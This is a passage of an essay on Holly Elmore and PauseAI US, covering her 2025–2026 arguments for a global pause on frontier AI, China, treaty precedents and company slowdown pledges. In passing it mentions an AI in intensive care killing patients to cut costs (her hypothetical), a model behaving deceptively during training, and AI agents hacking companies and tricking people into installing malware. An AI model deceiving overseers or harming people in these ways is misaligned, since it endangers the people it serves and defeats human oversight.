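Belrose also argued that if a worldwide pause did work, the governing power needed to enforce it would raise the risk of permanent global tyranny. MIRI's draft gives some reason for this worry, since it gives the American and Chinese governments control over research and most large collections of chips, and allows sanctions and, as a last resort, military strikes on countries trying to build superintelligence. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is worse, because superintelligence could put unrivalled power in the hands of between one and ten people. They also suggest safeguards such as narrow legal powers. Under their draft, a country can leave after twelve months' notice, though the others may first make sure that it cannot pursue superintelligence. The draft falls far short of creating a world government, but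 the powers it grants would have to grow if research restrictions failed and dangerous training became possible on ordinary computers.

### China and the other companies

Anthropic's Dario Amodei made the best-known objection in a Fox News interview that WXXI replayed. He said nobody can stop the AI bus because if Anthropic quit, the other American companies would continue, and if all of them quit, China would win. He thought they might still be able to steer it. Alex Karp, who runs the data company Palantir, has said he would strongly favour a complete pause if the United States had no adversaries.

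Elmore calls Amodei's story an excuse. She told WXXI that about five American companies do the very large training runs, while Chinese developers rely on distillation, or training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. She compared the Chinese developers to a water-skier, who cannot overtake the boat pulling him. She said that if Anthropic shut down, its imitators would lose something to copy.

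This is too simple, because DeepSeek still needed its own training run, at nearly half of PauseAI's limit, to make R1. Two years earlier, Elmore had told the Future of Life Institute that the Chinese government could probably build a model as good as GPT-4 if it wanted to. She argued then that China might not want to race.

In 2025 Scher and colleagues estimated that the nearest Chinese company might catch up about six months into an American pause, and in late 2026 the best Chinese models were still some months behind. The gap would stay steady if Chinese developers depended on American outputs, but a shortage of advanced chips could have the same effect, so the gap doesn't show that Elmore is right. The two explanations predict different outcomes only after the Americans stop. If she is right, Chinese progress would slow sharply once there was nothing left to copy, and catching up would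 take much longer than six months. If chips are the main constraint, Chinese companies would catch up and keep advancing.

Scher and colleagues conclude that a pause by one country isn't enough. Even if the United States and China agreed to pause, the next competitor would probably undermine their agreement within a couple of years if nobody enforced it elsewhere.

PauseAI has been inconsistent about whether a country should pause alone. In its 2024 and 2025 texts, it told individual countries, particularly the United States or California, to pause immediately, but also said that no country could be expected to give up its competitive advantage alone. PauseAI (2026) again gives this as the reason for a global pause, and PauseAI's *Theory of Change* extends the point to companies. The US group's platform calls for international cooperation and takes no position on going first. Elmore wrote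 in a forum comment that every developer has a moral duty to stop, whatever the others do. Speaking for herself, she added that a pause by one country would make the world safer than no pause, because competitors would have less American research to imitate.

In 2024 Elmore compared the AI race to two neighbours building bombs that might explode while they worked on them. If one neighbour won't stop, she argued, building a second bomb only adds to the danger. And if the United States paused and China destroyed the world a year later, everyone would at least have had the extra year. Her argument makes sense if whoever builds superintelligence loses control of it. Someone who thinks the winner could control it, and who fears Chinese power more than an accident, will want the United States to keep going. Such a person might still accept a treaty that inspectors could verify, and Karp's remark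 suggests he would at least have to consider one.

Political will is lacking for now. Scher and colleagues repeated that judgment in the version of their paper published in July 2026.

### What the precedents show

When a WXXI listener asked Elmore for a case in which the law came before the harm, she cited human cloning, which she said countries had stopped through diplomacy. No worldwide treaty bans it. The United Nations General Assembly adopted a non-binding declaration against it in 2005, by 84 votes to 34 with 37 abstentions. Many countries have their own bans, and a European protocol binds the states that have ratified it, but no international inspectors check laboratories. The restraint seems to have held anyway, perhaps because a cloned baby, unlike AI, would give nobody much money or military power.

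The Non-Proliferation Treaty is binding. Elmore described the nuclear powers as its enforcers, but the IAEA carries out the inspections that verify part of it, mostly in countries without nuclear weapons. Besides the five nuclear powers that the treaty recognises, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have acquired the bomb. The first three never joined the treaty, and North Korea withdrew from it. Four new nuclear states in more than half a century is a fairly good record, but a similar record for superintelligence would be disastrous if Elmore is right that a single uncontrolled system could kill everyone.

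PauseAI's favourite examples are blinding laser weapons and CFCs, the chemicals that damaged the ozone layer. The laser ban is the best answer to the listener's question, because governments agreed on it in 1995, before armies had used such weapons widely. It binds the countries that joined but has no inspections. Governments acted on CFCs after scientists had found the damage, and industry could develop substitutes. Scientists later detected illegal production in eastern China by measuring the air, a method that cannot detect a secret algorithm.

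Elmore told WXXI that she would like AI research to reach the level of certainty that CERN reached about its particle collider, which some people had feared would create a dangerous black hole. She quoted a tiny probability from memory. CERN's 2008 safety review rested mainly on the observation that cosmic rays have been hitting the Earth and other bodies for billions of years, often with more energy than the collider produces, and those bodies are still here. There is no such natural record for superintelligent AI, so the scientists whose agreement would end Elmore's pause would need another kind of evidence.

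## How her framing changed as the pause entered politics, 2025 to 2026

After Elmore published her case for a pause in September 2023, a reader named David Althaus asked whether she meant the campaign to be hostile. He preferred Martin Luther King's style of activism to Malcolm X's. He argued that confrontation makes everyone angrier and worse at reasoning, and can escalate into threats or violence. Elmore replied that she would be thrilled if mild advocacy kept working, but she would not rule out hostility, because it sometimes works where nothing else does. Violence was the only tactic she firmly ruled out. Neither had much evidence about which style works better. Althaus guessed that the animal-rights group PETA does more harm than good, while Elmore thought people move towards PETA's views and then forget that they ever held different ones.

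By mid-2026 she was calling AI safety researchers sellouts and imagining AI developers on trial. She still wanted the same treaty and pause, but she had changed her mind about who was obstructing them and who should decide when development restarts.

### Preparing people for a disaster

In May 2025 Elmore criticised a common hope in AI safety, that a smaller AI disaster (a "warning shot") would frighten governments into acting. She thought it callous to hope for deaths and expected the deaths to achieve nothing. In her example, an AI running the machines in intensive care units decides that costs and suffering would fall if the patients died, and several thousand of them die. Hospitals report the deaths separately. One blames a power cut and another a bad firmware update, while a relative suspects murder. By the time investigators find the cause, much of the public has moved on, and the rest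 may end up debating end-of-life care.

She gave three conditions for a warning shot to work. People must *already know* that the evidence it supplies would confirm that AI is dangerous and needs urgent action, they must be able to recognise it quickly, and it must point to an appropriate next step. ChatGPT served as a warning shot for her because she had thought for years about what it would mean if a computer could hold a conversation. An Anthropic experiment in which a model behaved deceptively during training did not do the same for the field. By her account, everyone in AI safety had agreed beforehand that such a result would be a reason to shut everything down, but the experts then argued about whether it counted.

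Some commenters preferred to prepare for "windows of opportunity", periods of unusual political and public attention, whatever the cause. Campaigners would write proposals in advance, build relationships, and hold back warnings that would damage their credibility now but sound more reasonable later. Elmore agreed with all of this and saw no conflict with her essay, but there is some. She wants people to hear the alarming view now so that they will recognise the event when it comes, whereas a campaigner protecting their credibility would sometimes keep quiet.

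The summer of 2026 partly tested Elmore's model. After reports of AI agents hacking companies and trying to trick people into installing malicious software, state legislators called this behaviour "a warning shot to us all" in *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (New York State Assembly, 2026). More than 1,200 employees of leading AI companies had already signed a petition for an international framework that could slow development, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026). Her model explains this fairly well, since legislators who had written AI safety laws and staff who knew the technology had the background to interpret the news. But many of the people with that background worked for the companies she was by then urging everyone to shun.

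### Condemning the companies and the people who join them

In November 2025 the philosopher Joe Carlsmith announced that he was joining Anthropic. He had worked at Open Philanthropy (now Coefficient Giving), a large funder of AI safety. In a long post about his doubts, he wrote that technology like Anthropic's had a significant probability of destroying humanity's future. Elmore responded publicly with "Sellout". She discussed his move with the podcaster Liron Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*, an episode she announced on 1 July 2026. She said Carlsmith had listed every reason not to take the job and then taken it, and that people had congratulated him for his honesty.

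Her quarrel with effective altruism began earlier. In 2024 she still called herself an effective altruist, though she refused to let the movement supervise her protests. In later forum comments she accused it of lacking courage and compared herself to "a spurned lover". By 2026 she had left the movement. She told Shapira that funders had trained people for technical safety work, where the best jobs were at AI companies, and that the movement's leading figures now worked at Anthropic. She also has a personal grievance, because Open Philanthropy declined to fund pause advocacy and gave her reasons she found nonsensical.

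In June 2026 Elmore set out to blog every day, and she defended her public call-outs in two of the posts. In *Holly's basilisk*, the harshest post of this period, she imagined a disaster that finally brings about a pause, followed by trials of AI developers modelled on those at Nuremberg, where the Allies tried Nazi leaders for crimes that no law had previously named. She expects the developers to offer what she calls the Anthropic Defense, that rivals or China would have built the technology anyway. In the same post she accused Anthropic of involvement in the bombing of a school during the Iran war in February 2026, though she conceded to Shapira that the public may never learn exactly what happened.

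Shapira is a member of PauseAI US and agrees with much of this, but he would not punish people retroactively. He wanted campaigners to get a pause into law first, with punishment only for those who then broke it. Elmore said it would be just to imprison people who knowingly ran such risks, though she had no particular law in mind and thought leniency might be useful in bargaining. A reader of her post said he would let company leaders enjoy being praised as heroes if the pause came soon, and would demand a tribunal only if a catastrophe came first. The reader's approach creates better incentives, because a developer who expects prison after any pause has a strong reason to prevent one.

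Shapira also objected to her guesses about motives. Elmore had said publicly that Dean Ball, a policy writer newly hired by OpenAI, would rather have worked at Anthropic. "You don't even know that," Shapira told her. He argued that two people can behave alike for opposite reasons, and that a wrong guess distracts listeners from her better points. Elmore admitted that she speculates more than debaters are supposed to. She calls the usual restraint "toxic charity", arguing that companies misrepresent their intentions and benefit whenever critics wait for proof.

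Elmore is right that companies benefit from the doubt, but she rarely needs to guess at people's motives, because if building frontier AI is wrong, it is wrong even for people who do it for sincere reasons. Readers can check that Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause, but not her belief that Carlsmith joined because the work was exciting.

Elmore thinks a humble approach only invites a rehearsed answer, so she tries to shame people by hitting them "in a sensitive place". She also suspects Anthropic makes some of its announcements to calm its employees. If so, the employees have real influence, and it matters a great deal whether her insults make them doubt the company or draw them closer together. Nobody seems to have measured which effect the insults have.

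Elmore has lost at least one ally over this approach. By her account, Eliezer Yudkowsky, MIRI's founder, disliked the call-outs and told her he feared what she would do with power in his movement. Althaus's worry about violence came up again after someone threw a Molotov cocktail at the gate of OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Nirit Weiss-Blatt, a critic of AI safety campaigners, blamed PauseAI's rhetoric. Elmore answered that the suspect had posted a few times on a server belonging to the international PauseAI, not her group, and that moderators had warned him over a message that was gloomy but not violent. She added that falsely accusing her of inciting an attack could also inspire violence. A few posts are weak evidence of his motive, but a campaign that describes named people as endangering everyone on Earth has to consider that some listeners may respond with violence.

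### From company offices to elected officials

When Elmore founded PauseAI US, she expected to spend much of her time protesting directly against companies. She told Shapira that small protests in San Francisco attracted press and addressed the obvious question of why nobody is in the street if AI is so dangerous. Other groups now hold protests, while PauseAI US concentrates on helping voters talk to their representatives. In 2026 she moved to Washington to be closer to that work and to meet officials herself.

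She has become both hostile to companies and cooperative with government. Her 2023 warning about depending on AI companies for access also applies to lobbyists, who depend on elected officials for access, although those officials have to answer to voters.

### Who may decide to restart

In 2023 Elmore presented the pause partly as a way to buy time for alignment research. In her May 2025 essay she still mentioned time for technical work, but she also said that people should use a halt to investigate the danger and get consent, through governance, from those affected. In her March 2026 radio interview, she named both public consent and scientific agreement as conditions for restarting. A few months later she told Shapira that she saw no solution to alignment "that doesn't start with governance".

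She argues that any machine able to do people great good will also be able to do them greater harm, and that only the way people govern it determines which they get. She also thinks no small team has the right to choose the values of a system that its makers expect to become so powerful. At Anthropic, the philosopher Amanda Askell leads the writing of a constitution that describes how the company's model, Claude, should behave. Shapira was less troubled by this, since Askell could gather other people's views. He worried more that a pleasant personality in today's chatbot is little evidence of how a far stronger system would act, and Elmore agreed.

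This makes the pause harder to end. Under her 2023 definition, proof of safety would have been enough to end it. Now the public could reject a system that every scientist thought safe, perhaps because it would take away their work or their say in how they live. The size of the risk also matters less. Elmore put the chance of disaster at 50 to 60%, higher than before, but someone who put it at 2% could still object that nobody had asked them.

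Her case still has two difficulties. She wants elected governments to make the decisions, yet her treaty has to include China, whose people cannot vote their leaders out. She has also told funders of technical safety research to stop funding it because she thinks the results mostly help developers, but scientists could hardly agree that the next step is safe without such research. She wants researchers to work under outside regulation instead of depending on the companies. That would partly solve the second problem, but somebody would have to pay for it.

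### Taking smaller steps without giving up the large one

Elmore combines a pause with lesser demands by giving a protest a "big ask", which is always to pause AI, and a "small ask". At a protest outside OpenAI in early 2024, the small ask was for the company to reverse a change to its usage policy that had preceded a Pentagon contract. The small ask gives reporters some news, while most onlookers remember only the slogan. Her press release for that protest mistakenly said that OpenAI had broken its charter, a much more serious charge, when she meant the usage policy. She corrected the materials, but one participant accused her of misleading people.

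The US government took a much larger step in the summer of 2026. According to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), fear of cyberattacks led an administration that publicly favoured deregulation to improvise restrictions, first on Anthropic's Fable and Mythos models and then on OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Elmore thought an executive order and export controls were a strange way to restrict Fable, but she was delighted. She said that people who had believed nobody could stop the technology had now watched the White House do it.

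Shapira thought Fable was probably doing more good than harm, because it helped defenders find security flaws and Anthropic had given them a head start. He compared AI progress to shuffleboard, in which each push scores more points until the puck slides off the end and loses them all. He wanted to stop pushing but keep the points. Elmore replied that surviving many rounds of Russian roulette doesn't make the next one safe. She thought a few quiet days after a release proved little, and that people would learn to turn back from danger only by practising now.

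They were arguing about two different decisions. Elmore's analogy gives a good reason not to train the next model, but it doesn't show that people should give up one they already have. In 2023 she had defined the pause to exclude existing products. She went beyond that definition when she supported the withdrawal of Fable, arguing that criminals could misuse the model and that companies needed to learn that they are subject to the law. The restriction also fell short of a pause, because it governed who could use a model and not what Anthropic trained next. By November, Epoch AI was reporting a record score for a successor, Fable 5.2, in *The Epoch Brief* (2026).

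State laws require less than a pause. New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, will make the largest developers publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). Neither duty stops a training run. Because their laws could not require companies to slow down, the act's sponsors and other legislators appealed to them to do so in September, according to Gounardes, Bores and colleagues' release *Lawmakers Behind Strictest US AI Laws Urge Tech Companies to Slow Down* (2026). Someone who wants a pause can support such laws for the information they produce, so long as legislators don't then treat the matter as settled.

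### How much public support she has

Elmore told Shapira that 60 to 80% of the public supports PauseAI US, depending on which part of its platform the pollster asks about. She named no polls, but support does vary greatly with the question. In a 2023 poll by the AI Policy Institute and YouGov that she often cited, 82% of American adults wanted to go slowly and deliberately with AI, and 82% did not trust technology executives to regulate themselves. In their July poll, just under half supported a legally enforced pause. The top of her range is therefore believable for general caution, but a poll would have to ask about an indefinite worldwide halt to show that much support for one.

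Elmore acknowledged in her May 2025 essay that people who favour a pause do not treat it as their top electoral issue. Data centres have since become more prominent in elections. A year before the 2026 midterms they mattered in only a few local contests, but by late October they were among the country's most visible political fights, according to Blood in the Machine's *Data centers, AI, and the 2026 elections* (2026). But someone can oppose a data centre because of noise or electricity bills and have no view on superintelligence. Blocking new sites would help Elmore's cause by limiting the growth of computing power, but companies could still train models in existing data centres.

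Party politics has not gone quite as Elmore feared. Donald Trump has not taken up her slogan. In September 2026, only months after his administration restricted Fable, he blamed "very negative forces" for exaggerated concerns about AI, according to The Times of Israel's *Anthropic boss urges AI slowdown*.

### The companies endorse a slowdown

On 12 September 2026 the four biggest AI labs endorsed a slower pace of development within nine hours of one another (Berkowitz, 2026, *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes*). Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, went first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he wrote, "We must slow the pace at which we improve the capabilities of AI models." He argued that AI had been advancing extremely fast since about the summer and that work on preventing its risks needed time to keep up. Altman and Elon Musk, who owns the AI company xAI, soon said they agreed.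 A few days earlier the researcher Jacob Coxon had quit Anthropic and left the industry, accusing Anthropic and OpenAI of "gambling with our lives".

Unlike Elmore, who wants an indefinite pause, Amodei wanted to keep building throughout and promised that progress would "still seem fast".

In his November sequel, Amodei suggested a waiting period of 60 to 90 days before developers may use a significantly stronger model to improve later ones. Lifland, who works on the AI Futures Project's forecasts, reports that such a rule, starting in January 2027, would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months. According to the same forecasts, Anthropic's own six-week delay to a training run would put off dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because other research continues in the meantime. These are medians from a very uncertain model, but even delays several times longer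 would be short compared with the decades that Elmore has said she could accept.

The companies' statements also leave open who sets the pace. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asked whether the industry should police itself, and pointed out that Amodei's company was winning the race he wanted to slow. Amodei's November proposals partly address this, since they would let government block the training and release of a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Elmore would presumably welcome that power, but regulators could use it only after identifying such a risk, so developers would still not bear the burden of proof.

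Her newsletter carried no reply to the September statements in the week after they appeared. In an earlier statement, Anthropic had said the world should have the option of slowing or temporarily pausing frontier AI. She had told Shapira that she saw that statement as a way to relieve tension among the staff. If Anthropic meant it, she said, the company would welcome any sign that China might cooperate, and it would simply pause.

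Lifland's own position is closer to hers. He would pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States was serious, and then try very hard to negotiate a slowdown. If China insisted on racing, he would have American companies resume, but as slowly as they could without losing. Elmore thinks they should stay paused even then.
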